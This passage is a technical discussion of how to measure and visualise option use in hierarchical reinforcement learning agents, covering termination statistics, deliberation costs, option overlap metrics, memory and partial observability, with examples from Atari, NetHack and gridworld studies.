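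*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) reports this collapse in Atari games. Without a penalty for stopping an option, the average termination probability quickly rose to 100%, and every option lasted a single step. The paper also shows the agent's path, coloured by option, in Amidar, a game in which the player covers a grid of corridors while avoiding enemies. With the penalty, the path had long stretches of one colour, which ended only at certain intersections.

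Long stretches of one colour do not rule out a collapse, because the controller may stop an option at every step and immediately pick it again. Suppose a controller with eight options picks option A 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the eight at random. It then switches away from A with probability 0.1 × 7/8 = 0.0875 per choice. Even if every option lasts one step, A's colour will appear in stretches averaging about 11 steps. Harb and colleagues state that the stretches in their figure are unbroken runs, and a separate panel marks where options stopped.

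Ammoura and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by reporting terminations, switches and duration separately. A termination counts even if the controller picks the same option again, while a switch requires a different option. A 100-step episode of one-step options might have 99 terminations before the last step but only 9 switches. A path coloured by option would then show ten stretches averaging ten steps, although the mean option duration is one step.

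A histogram of durations makes a collapse easy to see. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets this as a coding exercise. The three faults look like this:

| Fault | Coloured path | Histogram of durations |
|---|---|---|
| Options stop after one step | Speckled, or in long stretches if the controller keeps picking one option again | A single bar at 1 |
| An option never stops | One colour until the episode ends | Bars at the lengths of the episodes |
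| Options duplicate one another | Different colours on similar paths | Looks normal |

The histogram shows how durations vary around the mean. A mean of 12 steps could come from runs that all last about 12 steps, from an even mix of 1-step and 23-step runs, or from a rule that stops the option with probability 1/12 at every step, wherever the agent is. Under that rule, the most common duration is one step, half of all runs last eight steps or fewer, and the bars shrink steadily to the right. An analyst who sees this shape should check whether β varies from place to place.

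An ordinary histogram of run lengths counts each run once. If 90 runs last one step and 10 runs last 90 steps, the bar at 1 is by far the tallest, but the long runs take up 900 of the 990 steps. A second histogram that weights each run by its number of steps would show this. Runs cut short by the end of an episode should have their own colour, because the option might have continued.

### Rare options and evenly used options

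An option that runs only briefly may still be important. Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, trained simulated robots with two options each. In standard locomotion tasks, the robot used one option to gain momentum at the start of the episode and the other for the rest of it, so there was little hierarchy after the start. If the first option ran for 20 steps out of 1,000, it would account for only 2% of the steps, and a reader might dismiss it as unused.

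The team also built a task in which a one-legged robot has to get past slippery blocks of ice. The robot used one option to hop along when no block was near and both options to cross a block. Only the agent with options solved this task. Klissarov and colleagues concluded that options help most when a task divides naturally into parts. The same method can therefore divide the work usefully between options in one environment and hardly at all in another, so an analyst has to count option use again in each environment.

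Using options evenly is not a sign that they are useful. *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) measured each option's share of use in agents with two, four or eight options. Agents that failed their task typically used their options more evenly than those that succeeded. According to the paper, an agent that never succeeds gets no signal about which option did well, so no option specialises and the controller chooses almost at random. Hindsight experience replay lets an agent learn from a failed attempt by treating the result as if it had been the goal. Successful agents trained this way used their options unevenly but left none completely unused.

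The bars in that paper are averages over five or ten training runs, and averaging alone can make option use look even. An agent with four options might rely on just one in each run, but it might be option 1 in some runs and option 3 in others. With enough runs, the four averages would all approach 25%. Sorting the options from most used to least used within each run before averaging avoids this problem.

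### Switching and deliberation costs

In the 2016 option-critic Atari experiments, the algorithm added 0.01 to A, the estimated advantage of continuing an option, before updating β, the probability of ending it. This helped prevent options from shrinking, because an option whose estimated return was less than 0.01 below the alternative's became longer instead of shorter.

Harb and colleagues interpreted this margin as a deliberation cost, a price η that the agent pays each time an option stops. The idea is that choosing an option takes computation, while carrying it out is cheap. If an option continues with probability κ at every step, its expected discounted duration is d = 1 ÷ (1 − γκ), and its average cost per step is:

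η ÷ d = η(1 − γκ)

With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.02, a one-step option has κ = 0 and incurs a penalty of 0.02 per step. An option with κ = 0.9 has a discounted duration of about 9.2 steps and incurs a penalty of about 0.002 per step. Longer options spread the penalty over more steps, so the objective favours keeping them.

The right cost is hard to find. Harb and colleagues tried nine settings on four games, and the table below gives final scores for six of the nine and for the agent with no cost. An "immediate" cost adjusts β using only the next stop, while a "cumulative" cost also includes later stops, discounted like rewards.

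| Cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.010, immediate | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.020, immediate | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.030, immediate | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| 0.005, cumulative | 323 | 3,200 | 407 | 0 |
| 0.010, cumulative | 421 | 700 | 182 | 13,835 |
| 0.025, cumulative | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |

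An immediate cost of 0.020 improved the score in all four games, but some other settings did worse than no cost. The table gives one number per setting with no spread across training runs, so small differences may be noise. Harb and colleagues note that the effect depends on the size of the cost relative to the returns, so a game with many large rewards needs a higher cost. Klissarov and colleagues likewise found in their robot experiments that performance did not rise in proportion to the cost, and they described having to set the cost by hand as a problem.

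During training, MODAC subtracts a fixed switching cost from the controller's return whenever an option stops and after every primitive action. In the gridworld, this cost was 0.05 and the reward for reaching the goal was 1. Ignoring discounting, the total subtracted would be 0.60 for a trip of 12 primitive actions and 0.10 for the same trip made with two options. Veeriah and colleagues used 0.03 in DeepMind Lab and 0.1 in Atari. They chose the gridworld value because it produced the most useful options for new tasks, which is a better criterion than option length alone.

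The new controller received no penalty for its choices in the test tasks, so its preference for options in DeepMind Lab cannot be a response to one. However, a penalty did apply while the options were being learned, and it may have affected their average length of 12 steps. A caption that gives a mean duration should also state any penalty used in training.

Ammoura and colleagues object that a fixed penalty for stopping an option has no effect if it is too low and keeps the agent in an option it should leave if it is too high. Their own penalty equals the current option's value minus that of the best alternative, or zero if the difference is negative. If the current option is worth 0.80 and the best alternative 0.75, the penalty is 0.05. Once an alternative is worth 0.82, the penalty is zero.

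An agent cannot learn such a cost by maximising its return, because the cost is only subtracted from the return and so the best cost would always be zero. Ammoura and colleagues therefore train the cost separately to match the lead. In Pinball, after the goal moved, their agent succeeded in 52% of the first ten episodes, compared with 18% for an agent with a fixed cost.

*When Do Options Help?* describes two earlier remedies, the deliberation cost and the Termination Critic's separate objective, as stopgaps because they keep β away from 1 without removing the reason it moves there. On this view, long options in an agent trained with a deliberation cost are evidence that the cost worked, but a separate comparison is needed to show whether they help with the task.

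### How Scalable Option Learning's agent plays NetHack

The most thorough published set of counts comes from Henaff and colleagues, who trained SOL on NetHack for 30 billion steps. They gave the agent two options and chose a reward for each. The Score option earns reward for increases in the game score, and the Health option for gains in hit points. The controller's reward is the score.

They also analysed two small tasks built with MiniHack:

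- **ZombieHorde** has more zombies than the agent can fight at once, and a temple where it can retreat to heal. It uses the same two options as NetHack.
- **TreasureDash** gives the agent 40 steps to collect gold, worth 1 point per piece, and reach a staircase, worth 20. The options are Gold and Stairs.

Henaff and colleagues first measured how much of each reward the agent gained while each option was running, divided by how long the option ran, and averaged this over 500 episodes.

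| Task | Option | Effect on its own reward | Effect on the other option's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack and ZombieHorde | Score | Gains more score than Health does | Loses health |
| NetHack and ZombieHorde | Health | Regains health | Gains less score |
| TreasureDash | Gold | Collects gold | Does not reach the stairs |
| TreasureDash | Stairs | Reaches the stairs | Collects no gold |

The last column shows that the agent loses health under the Score option and regains it under the Health option, which tells us more than whether training worked. Some of the difference may come from the circumstances in which each option runs, however. The controller tends to call Health when the agent is hurt, and an agent at full health has nothing to regain. Running both options from the same saved states would separate the effect of the option from the effect of the starting state.

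SOL's controller chooses a length for each option from eight possibilities between 1 and 128 steps. Henaff and colleagues argue that these lengths do not collapse to one. If 16 steps of Health is the best course, the controller can call Health once for 16 steps, twice for 8 or four times for 4, and earn almost the same reward each way. A training bonus for varied choices encourages the controller to spread its choices over these possibilities. Training therefore partly produces the spread of lengths, and only departures from an even spread suggest that the controller has learned something about timing.

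Such departures are clear in TreasureDash. The controller chose 16 steps for Gold, which is ideal because the agent collects 8 pieces while walking right for 16 steps and needs the remaining 24 to walk back to the stairs. For Stairs, it chose 32, 64 and 128 with similar frequency. All three have the same result, because the episode ends when the agent reaches the stairs after 24 steps. A histogram of chosen lengths therefore has three bars for this behaviour, while a histogram of completed lengths would have one.

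In ZombieHorde, the controller called the Score option for shorter periods than the Health option. Healing takes about ten steps per hit point, so an agent with 7 of its 14 hit points needs about 70 steps to recover. Combat is less predictable, and a short call lets the controller switch options after an unlucky fight. Henaff and colleagues suggest that the risks also differ, since fighting too long can kill the agent, while resting too long only wastes time.

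The NetHack lengths were more spread out, though those for Score still tended to be shorter. Henaff and colleagues point out that some NetHack actions take several game turns, so healing needs fewer agent steps. The bonus for varied choices was also ten times as strong in NetHack as in the small tasks, which may have flattened the histogram.

### When the controller chose Health

Henaff and colleagues then counted the controller's choices according to the agent's health and experience level, a number that rises as the agent wins fights. As expected, the controller called Health more often when health was low. It also called Health more often at low experience levels, and at level 1 it did so 96% of the time.

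The researchers watched trajectories and found that while Health was running, the agent still fought monsters that attacked it but did not go looking for them. It stayed on the first few floors of the dungeon and gained experience by fighting the weaker monsters that came along, rather than spending the start of the game resting, as the option's name suggests. Later it used Score more, attacked monsters and explored deeper. Henaff and colleagues compare this with successful human players, who go deeper only when they are strong enough.

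At level 1, "stay near the start and fight only in self-defence" would have been a better label than "Health". Both labels fit the option's reward, because a monster left alive keeps taking hit points. Even when designers choose an option's reward and name the option after it, the option's behaviour may be broader than its name.

The 96% is a share of controller calls, so the share of time could be different. If Health calls at level 1 lasted twice as long as Score calls, Health would fill 98% of the steps. A similar count would also be more informative if it divided the data by both health and level. If low-level characters are hurt more often, a count by level alone could reflect their injuries rather than their level. A high share of Health calls among level 1 characters with full hit points would show that level itself matters.

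### Measuring overlap between options

An agent's score is no help in finding duplicate options. In both MiniHack tasks, Henaff and colleagues gave SOL extra copies of its two options, up to four of each, and performance did not change significantly. To measure how similar two options are, they calculated the normalised mutual information (NMI) between the options' actions over 100 episodes. If X is the action of one option and Y is the action of the other, then:

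NMI = I(X; Y) ÷ min(H(X), H(Y))

H is entropy, as in the Termination Critic's formula, but applied here to actions. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one action helps to predict the other:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) P(y))]

NMI is 0 if the two options' actions are unrelated and 1 if the actions of the option that varies less can be predicted perfectly from the other's. Only one option acts at a time, so calculating P(x, y) requires a way to pair their actions. Henaff and colleagues do not say how they did this. A natural method is to compute the action each option would take in every recorded state, which is easy with SOL because one network computes both.

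Suppose each of two options goes left in half of the states and right in the other half, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. They agree in 90% of states. Both then go left in 45% of states and both go right in 45%, and each of the two ways to disagree accounts for 5%. If the actions were unrelated, every combination would have a probability of 0.25. The mutual information is:

0.9 × log₂(0.45 ÷ 0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05 ÷ 0.25) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531

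Dividing by 1 bit gives an NMI of 0.53. Changing how often the options agree gives these values:

| How often the options agree | NMI |
|---|---|
| Always | 1 |
| In 90% of states | 0.53 |
| In 50% of states | 0 |
| In 10% of states | 0.53 |
| Never | 1 |

Two options that always do the opposite of each other score as high as two identical ones, because each option's action perfectly predicts the other's. A high score therefore shows that the options are related, but they could be duplicates or opposites.

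Low scores are ambiguous too. If two options with identical policies choose actions by coin toss in every state, their actions are independent and the NMI is 0. If one option always goes left and the other always goes right, both entropies are zero and the NMI is undefined, even though the options never choose the same action.

| Task | NMI |
|---|---|
| TreasureDash | 0.018 |
| ZombieHorde | 0.154 |
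| NetHack | 0.388 |

Henaff and colleagues take these low scores as further evidence that the options behave differently, and point out that the lowest score is in TreasureDash, where the two rewards have nothing in common. Their measurements of reward per option support this interpretation, but the scores alone would be weak evidence. In TreasureDash, Gold mostly moves right and Stairs mostly moves left, so neither option's action varies much, and knowing one helps little in predicting the other. The higher score in NetHack is consistent with Health also fighting, but does not show which behaviour the options share.

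A second number resolves most of the ambiguity. For each state, the analyst adds up the absolute differences between the two options' action probabilities and halves the total. Averaging this over states gives 0 for the two options that choose actions by coin toss and 1 for options that always go in opposite directions.

### Option use by time step and across seeds

A usage share for a whole episode does not show when the agent used each option. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) counted option use at every time step. Their agents collect materials and make a hammer in small grid worlds. The team learned four options from demonstrations of other tasks, then trained many controllers from scratch on one task, all using these options.

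Different agents can complete the task in different orders, which would blur a count by time step. Vereecken and colleagues therefore reduced each trajectory to a "story", the sequence of important events in it. They randomly selected 100 trajectories with the most common story, in which the agent gets stone, makes the hammer's head, gets wood, makes the handle and assembles the hammer. Each came from a different controller. Their "option occupancy graph" shows how many of the 100 were using each option, or a primitive action, at each step:

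- **Option 4** was active at the first step in nearly 60 trajectories.
- **Options 1 and 2** usually came next. The agent can take either of two equally short routes at this point, and each option handled one of them.
- **Option 3** was more common towards the end, although the controllers seemed to prefer primitive actions there.

If the options had been interchangeable, each would have been about equally common at every step. The pattern recurred across separately trained controllers, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of any one of them. However, it does not describe every use of the options, because the graph leaves out trajectories with other stories.

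The total alone could not have explained options 1 and 2. If 50 trajectories use one option at a given step and 50 use the other, each agent might be sticking to one route, or every agent might be alternating between the options. Vereecken and colleagues had to look at individual trajectories, and found that some used both options.

The bars at the right-hand end of the graph can also mislead readers. The shortest solution takes 14 steps and the longest trajectory took 24, so the number of agents still running falls sharply from step 15. Plotting percentages would keep the bars the same height, even though the last few might represent only two or three slow agents. Printing the number of agents still running under each bar prevents readers from giving the last bars too much weight.

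When the team learned the options again with different seeds, they behaved quite differently. The occupancy graph changed, and so did the most common story, though it was still an optimal way to make the hammer. Vereecken and colleagues explain that many different sets of options fit the same demonstrations equally well. The 100 controllers therefore give good evidence about one set of options, but that set is only a single sample of what the learning method produces. To describe the method, an analyst has to repeat the whole process from option learning onwards with different seeds and show a separate graph for each.

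## Where visual inspection breaks down

A person can study only a few dozen paths, whereas a computer can count option use over thousands of episodes. In a large environment, a few dozen paths may not show important behaviour, and even a complete set would leave out much of what the agent responds to.

### Rare behaviour

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of episodes, the probability that it appears at least once in n randomly chosen episodes is:

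1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an agent walks in circles in 2% of its episodes. The chance of seeing this at least once is:

| Episodes plotted | Chance that the behaviour appears |
|---|---|
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 149 | 95% |

One example is rarely enough to work out what the agent is doing. The analyst would need 313 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least three examples.

A figure with missing behaviour looks just like a complete one, so the only warning is the number of episodes in the caption.

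The remedy is to have a program search the whole log for unusual episodes, such as those with the lowest return, the longest time without progress or an uncommon sequence of options. The caption should give the number of episodes searched and the selection criteria, because the selected episodes don't show typical behaviour. The search finds only the kinds of oddity that someone thought to look for.

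### Levels that never repeat

In a fixed maze, an analyst can draw 149 paths on one background, and a rare detour will stand out from the usual routes. This doesn't work if the environment generates a new layout for every episode. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent playing NetHack is highly unlikely to encounter exactly the same level twice. Drawing 149 episodes would therefore require at least 149 maps.

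If the analyst overlays paths from different maps, many of them will cross the walls of whichever map is in the background. The paths of an option that always goes to the nearest door will look like a shapeless cloud, because the door is in a different place each time.

One remedy is to plot each run relative to where the option started. If the agent started at (x₀, y₀) facing at an angle θ, measured anticlockwise from east, its later position (x, y) becomes:

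- distance forward = (x − x₀) cos θ + (y − y₀) sin θ
- distance to the left = −(x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ

This shows whether an option tends to go straight or turn left. But it removes the walls, so an option that follows corridors may appear to wander.

Another remedy is to replace the map with landmarks that recur in every game. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) draws several NetHack landmarks as a small graph and reports how often each agent reached them. The entrance to the Gnomish Mines, a side branch, is always between dungeon levels 2 and 4, and a character called the Oracle is always between levels 5 and 9 of the main branch.

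An agent without hierarchy entered the Mines in fewer than half of its episodes, probably because it always went down and never returned for an entrance it had missed. The team's hierarchical agent often reached both branches, while Scalable Option Learning tended to favour one or the other, depending on the training seed. The graph makes these differences easy to see across thousands of maps, but it doesn't show how an agent moves within a level.

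### What the agent knows

A reader looking at a maze from above can see a goal that a wall hides from an agent with a first-person view. If the agent walks past, the reader may wrongly conclude that the option avoids the goal.

A harder case arises when two places look the same to the agent. Take an invented maze with two corridors that are identical from the inside. The exit is to the left at the end of the west corridor and to the right at the end of the east one. Before entering, the agent passes a flickering lamp, which is lit 80% of the time outside the west corridor and 30% of the time outside the east one. The agent turns left if it saw the lamp lit and right if it didn't. With 100 runs in each corridor, the typical result is:

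| Corridor | Lamp | Runs | Probability of "west", given the lamp | Turn | On the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | Lit | 80 | 73% | Left | Towards the exit |
| West | Dark | 20 | 22% | Right | Away from the exit |
| East | Lit | 30 | 73% | Left | Away from the exit |
| East | Dark | 70 | 22% | Right | Towards the exit |

The agent finds the exit in 150 of the 200 runs, while one that ignored the lamp and always turned the same way would find it in only 100. The option makes the same choice every time it has the same information, but a reader would probably call it unreliable because a fifth of the western paths on the map turn away from the exit for no visible reason.

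When this problem occurs, a group of paths coincides and then splits for no reason visible on the map. If the analyst suspects the lamp, colouring the paths by what the agent saw there would explain the split. But it is hard to know which observation to try. If the agent can receive four different observations at each step, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences over ten steps. If it also chooses among four actions between observations, there are about 275 billion possible histories.

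Cupiał and colleagues therefore define options for NetHack over histories instead of states. An option's initiation set contains histories, and its policy and termination function take a history as input. Veeriah and colleagues likewise give MODAC's controller a sequence of observations, which they call the state. To draw such an option completely, an analyst would need one arrow for every history, even though many histories may lead to the same action.

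A partial remedy is to grey out, at each step, the map cells that the agent has not yet seen. A goal behind a wall then stays hidden in the figure until it comes into the agent's view. The figure still does not show whether the agent noticed the goal or remembers it.

### Options that store a memory

Sometimes the active option records what the agent saw earlier. Ishida and Henriques (2024) built a task to test this in *SOAP-RL*. The agent starts at the left end of a corridor, in a cell that is blue or red with equal probability, and moves right until it reaches a fork. One branch gives a reward of 1 and the other −1, and the colour of the starting cell determines which is which. The agent sees only the colour of its current cell, so it can no longer see the starting colour when it has to choose.

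With the SOAP method, the agent learned to use one option after a blue start and another after a red start. It keeps that option along the corridor, and at the fork the option determines which way it goes. The agent's two actions are "up" and "down", but before the fork both move it one cell to the right. The two paths are therefore identical until the last move, whatever actions the options' policies choose before then.

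If an analyst coloured these paths by option, the colour would show what the agent saw at the start. Nothing in the corridor would explain the difference. Ishida and Henriques describe the options as "move up at the end of the corridor" and "move down at the end", but labels based on the starting colour would fit the paths equally well.

An option can work as memory only if the agent keeps it until the fork. In option-critic, the controller chooses each new option from the current observation alone. If an option stops in the middle of the corridor, the controller has no record of the starting colour or the previous option. With 18 plain cells before the fork and a β of 0.05 in each, the original option would still be running at the fork only 40% of the time. In SOAP, the choice of the next option also depends on the current one, so the agent can pass the information from one option to the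 next.

The results show how much this matters. Scores run from 0 for a random agent to 1 for the best agent tested:

| Agent | Corridor length 3 | Length 10 | Length 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Recurrent network | 1.00 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| Option-critic variant | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| SOAP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the longest corridor, the option-critic agent did little better than chance, so its colours could not have been a reliable record of the start. An analyst therefore cannot assume that an option's colour encodes a memory just because the task requires one.

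SOAP also complicates the colouring, because it tracks a probability for each option given everything the agent has observed and done. Suppose a blue start makes one of two options 95% likely, and the agent has a 1% chance of switching to the other option in each of the 18 plain cells. If its actions provide no further evidence, the first option's probability falls to 81% by the fork. A plot coloured by the most likely option would show the same solid colour throughout. Fading the colour as the probability falls would show the memory weakening.

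Averages can also mislead. If two options behave identically in 19 cells of a corridor and oppositely at the fork, the average difference between their action probabilities is only 1 in 20, or 0.05. An analyst might dismiss them as duplicates, even though their difference at the fork determines whether the agent succeeds. Before merging two similar options, it helps to tabulate which early observations came before each one.

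Four options can distinguish at most four remembered situations, or two bits of information. Ishida and Henriques acknowledge that discrete options hold much less information than a recurrent network's memory, and that this may be a handicap in harder tasks. When an agent has both options and recurrent memory, the option's colour may show only a small part of what the agent remembers.

### Drawing memory beside the path

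One response is to display the network's memory directly. Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019) built *DRLViz*, a tool that does this for agents with recurrent networks. They tested it on an agent without options in a first-person 3D game, where the agent had to collect four items in a fixed order: green armour, red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere. Collecting an item out of order ended the episode.

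The agent's memory is 128 numbers between −1 and 1. DRLViz draws them as a heat map with one row per number and one column per time step, using blue for negative values and orange for positive ones. It shows the agent's path from above beside the heat map. Timelines below show information from the simulator, such as the agent's health and whether an item is in view. If the user selects part of the path, the tool shows the memory at those steps.

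Three researchers used the tool to study 20 recorded episodes. One noticed a row that was blue until the green armour came into view and orange from then on, and took it to mean "has seen the green armour", which fitted that episode perfectly. In another episode, the row began near zero. The researcher realised that the agent had started the first episode with the red armour in view, but could see no armour at the start of this one, and reinterpreted the row as recording both whether the agent had seen any armour and whether it had collected the green one.

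With so many rows, some will match an event by coincidence. If each of 128 independent rows had a 1% chance of changing around when an item appeared, there would be a 72% chance that at least one did. Jaunet and colleagues therefore treat such findings as hypotheses to check outside the tool, for example with statistics.

Visualising an agent's memory also doesn't show how the agent uses it. Another researcher saw the agent enter the same dead end twice and concluded that its memory did not contain the dead end, but the memory might have contained it without affecting the agent's choice. Many of the stored values may also hardly matter. In a simpler game, when Jaunet and colleagues set the less active half of a 512-number memory to zero, the agent survived for an average of 494 steps instead of 504.

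The tool's uncertainty measure needs rescaling. It equals 1 minus the variance of the action probabilities, where 1 means the agent is completely unsure. With five actions, it never falls below 0.84, even when the agent is certain, so every decision would look doubtful on an axis from 0 to 1.

An analyst could adapt DRLViz for an option agent by adding a coloured strip under the heat map to show the active option. If a group of rows changes just before the option does, those rows are worth investigating. However, Jaunet and colleagues say that beyond about 1,200 steps or 1,000 memory values, each cell becomes smaller than a pixel. The NetHack episodes of Cupiał and colleagues can last 5,000 steps.

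### Health, hunger and inventory

Some state variables, such as health, have no location on a map, even when the agent can observe the full state. An agent in NetHack may cross the same room under one option when healthy and another when injured, as happened with Scalable Option Learning's Health and Score options. On a map coloured by option, this appears as a change of colour in an ordinary stretch of corridor, with no door, item or junction nearby.

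The code-based skills of Cupiał and colleagues are a clear example because their stopping rules are known. A skill stops early if the agent loses health or a hostile monster comes within reach. On a map, these stopping points would be scattered wherever fights broke out. An analyst might conclude that the skills stop at random, even though the rule is exact.

Healing may not show up on a trajectory plot at all. Matthews and colleagues found that their agents learned a sequence of key presses that makes the character wait and heal for 99 turns, which would appear on the plot as a single point.

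The simplest remedy is to place timelines for health, hunger and important items under the path, all on the same time axis. Another is to replace the map with a plot whose axes are two other quantities, such as health and dungeon level, and mark each choice of option as a dot. If the controller chooses an option mainly when health is low, that option's dots will form a band that would be invisible on a map.

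Splitting the figure into panels works only when there are few variables. Three bands of health, three of hunger and two kinds of armour already require 18 panels. If the analyst sorts 149 episodes by their starting conditions, each panel will contain about eight on average, which is too few to reveal a behaviour that occurs 2% of the time.

### Options without fixed identities

Colouring by option assumes that the agent has a short list of options. In the method of Matthews and colleagues, called Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces (HBS), the controller instead sends the lower level a blend of five rewards:

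- exploring new parts of the dungeon
- going back up to an earlier level
- putting on better armour
- eating
- gaining experience, mostly by killing enemies

The controller sets a coefficient for each of the five rewards, and the lower-level policy tries to maximise the weighted sum. A blend of rewards might put full weight on exploring, half on eating and none on the rest. Each coefficient appears to have three possible values in the published settings, which would give 3⁵ = 243 blends, far more than a reader can tell apart by colour.

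Some of these blends have the same aim. If the three values are 0, ½ and 1, then half weight on eating alone and full weight on eating alone differ only in strength. Removing such repeats, and the blend with no reward, leaves 211 distinct aims. Giving each coefficient vector its own colour would therefore show differences that may not matter.

Mixing colours in proportion to the five coefficients would lose information, because screen colours have only three components. It could also mislead readers. A purple halfway between red and blue suggests a behaviour halfway between the two originals, but Matthews and colleagues note that a blend of two rewards can produce behaviour found at neither extreme. They also don't require any of the five rewards to produce sensible behaviour on its own.

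A better display has five narrow strips below the path, one for each coefficient, with darker shading for higher values. Each strip has a meaning because people wrote the rewards, unlike the numbers in an unlabelled latent goal. The display still shows the behaviour the controller specified, which may differ from what the agent did. For example, the coefficient for eating may be high when the agent has no food.

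Returning to a short list of options would make the figure easier to read, but it might make the agent perform worse. Matthews and colleagues trained HBS and Scalable Option Learning for 40 billion steps on NetHack with different numbers of rewards. HBS generally improved as they added rewards, while Scalable Option Learning, which has to pick one reward at a time, got worse.

A sequence of blends also may not reflect a long-term plan. Changing how strongly the controller discounted distant rewards had little effect on HBS's performance. Even with a discount factor near 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, HBS outperformed a non-hierarchical agent with a horizon of about 2,000. Matthews and colleagues suggest that hierarchy helps in their method by improving exploration.

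### Options that help but have no stable meaning

An option can be hard to interpret even when everything about it is visible. In *Iterative Option Discovery for Planning, by Planning*, Young and Sutton (2023) used the same method in several environments and could easily interpret the options in one but not in another. In their method, a planner simulates possible futures before each action. The method learns a set of options such that, in every state, at least one agrees with the planner's choices for several steps. The options then help the planner decide which futures to simulate.

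In Compass, the readable case, the agent starts in a random cell of a 15 × 15 grid. One edge gives a reward of 1 and the other three give −1. The agent cannot see which edge is good, but the planner can find out by simulation. The four learned options matched the four directions almost perfectly, and arrows drawn over the grid made this obvious.

Such options help a planner simulate long, straight routes. If the good edge is five cells away, a planner that picks a random direction at every step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of simulating the straight route. If it picks one of four directional options at random and sticks to it, the chance is 1 in 4.

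In the unreadable case, the agent has to solve a maze using a separate control panel, an 8 × 8 grid with buttons for up, down, left and right. The agent moves around the panel, and every eighth step the last button it reached determines the move made in the maze. The agent can see the whole environment. Planning with five learned options gave much better results than planning with a single learned policy.

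Young and Sutton drew the arrows of all five options across the whole panel for five random maze states. One option tended to move up, but they could find no clear interpretation for the others. They then ran each option 1,000 times from the centre of the panel in each of 1,000 random states and recorded which button it reached first. To measure how well the option predicted the button, they used mutual information:

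| Comparison | Uncertainty about the button | Reduction from knowing the option | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states together | 1.31 | 0.19 | 15% |
| Within one state, averaged over states | 0.87 | 0.36 | 41% |

The options differed considerably within any one state, but what each option did changed from state to state. For example, suppose option 1 goes to the "up" button in maze A and the "left" button in maze B, while option 2 does the opposite. Within either maze, the option predicts the button perfectly. If the mazes are equally common and the analyst combines them, each option reaches each button half the time, so the option no longer helps predict the button.

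This result fits the training objective, which rewards the set of options for containing a good one in each state. Nothing requires option 1 to mean the same thing in two mazes. In Compass, the options developed stable meanings anyway because the same four directions are useful everywhere.

This failure shows up when an option's arrows are clear in each panel but disagree between panels. Averaging the panels would only blur the arrows. The analyst can report both shares above and give labels such as "goes to 'up' in this maze", but there may be no shorter description that fits every maze.

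### Making the world fully observable

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the environment. Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, modified Craftax, a 2D survival game, so that the agent could see the full state from above. They also removed its randomness, reduced the number of actions and used a planner to generate 500 expert demonstrations for each task.

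The HiSD method divides recordings into skills by looking for stretches of similar images. It then finds repeated sequences of skills and arranges them in a tree. For example, collecting wood and building a workbench might form one branch of a larger task. The evaluation compared the results with reference labels based on game events, such as changes in the inventory.

They also tested HiSD on unmodified Minecraft, which is partially observable. The overlap score below is 100% when the discovered segments match the reference labels exactly. The tree counts come from HiSD's best run out of five:

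| Recordings | Labelled skills | Overlap score | Different trees in 500 episodes | Trees from the reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax, stone pickaxe, fixed order | 5 | 66% | 36 | 1 |
| Craftax, stone pickaxe, varied order | 5 | 59% | 47 | 7 |
| Minecraft, skills grouped | 14 | 38% | 500 | 151 |
| Minecraft, all skills | 44 | 31% | 500 | 293 |

A reader could summarise 500 Craftax episodes with a few dozen trees, but every Minecraft episode had a different tree. Partial observability is one possible reason, but the Minecraft recordings also had more skills, more complicated controls and a demonstrator that wandered and repeated itself. The comparison does not show how much each of these contributed.

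Harvey and colleagues point out that in Minecraft's first-person view, walking towards wood looks the same as walking towards stone. HiSD labels these stretches using the surrounding frames, including later ones. The label may reflect what the agent went on to collect, so it is not evidence of what the agent intended at the time.

Making the game fully observable changes the problem the agent faces. The agent never has to search for wood that is out of sight or remember where it saw stone, so its skills cannot show how an agent would do those things. With randomness removed, it also never has to recover from bad luck. A clear figure from the modified game is good evidence about that game, but the analyst would have to study the original separately.

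### Writing skills as code

Another approach is to keep the difficult environment and make the skills readable. Cupiał and colleagues wrote CodeHack, a library of Python skills for NetHack, and used language models as controllers. In their experiments, the controllers had 78 skills available, with names such as `explore`, `fight_melee` and `leave_shop`. An analyst can read a skill's code to find out what it does or when it stops.

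The skills still depend on history, but their memory is readable too. The library records the tiles, doors, traps and items the agent has seen, so an analyst can print the information available to a skill when it selected a route. With a recurrent network, the analyst would have to infer this from a heat map.

In this case, the readable skills also performed better than primitive actions. Across 14 language models, they raised average progress through the game from 0.69% to 1.98% and cut the cost per episode from $4.35 to $0.59. Much of the saving came from calling the language model less often, because each skill can carry out many actions.

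The team built the library using human knowledge of NetHack and repeatedly tested and repaired the skills, but still found situations it did not cover. In one episode, a guard demanded that the agent drop its gold, but no skill did this. After several unproductive calls, the agent used primitive actions to drop the gold and leave, then returned to `explore`. In another episode, the skill for ranged combat returned without doing anything, so the agent used primitive actions to throw a javelin.

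With both skills and primitive actions available to the controller, the agent made 95% as much progress as with skills alone, and generally depended less on any one group of skills. However, some stretches of its behaviour again have no name. An analyst should mark these on the figure, since the skill library may be incomplete there.

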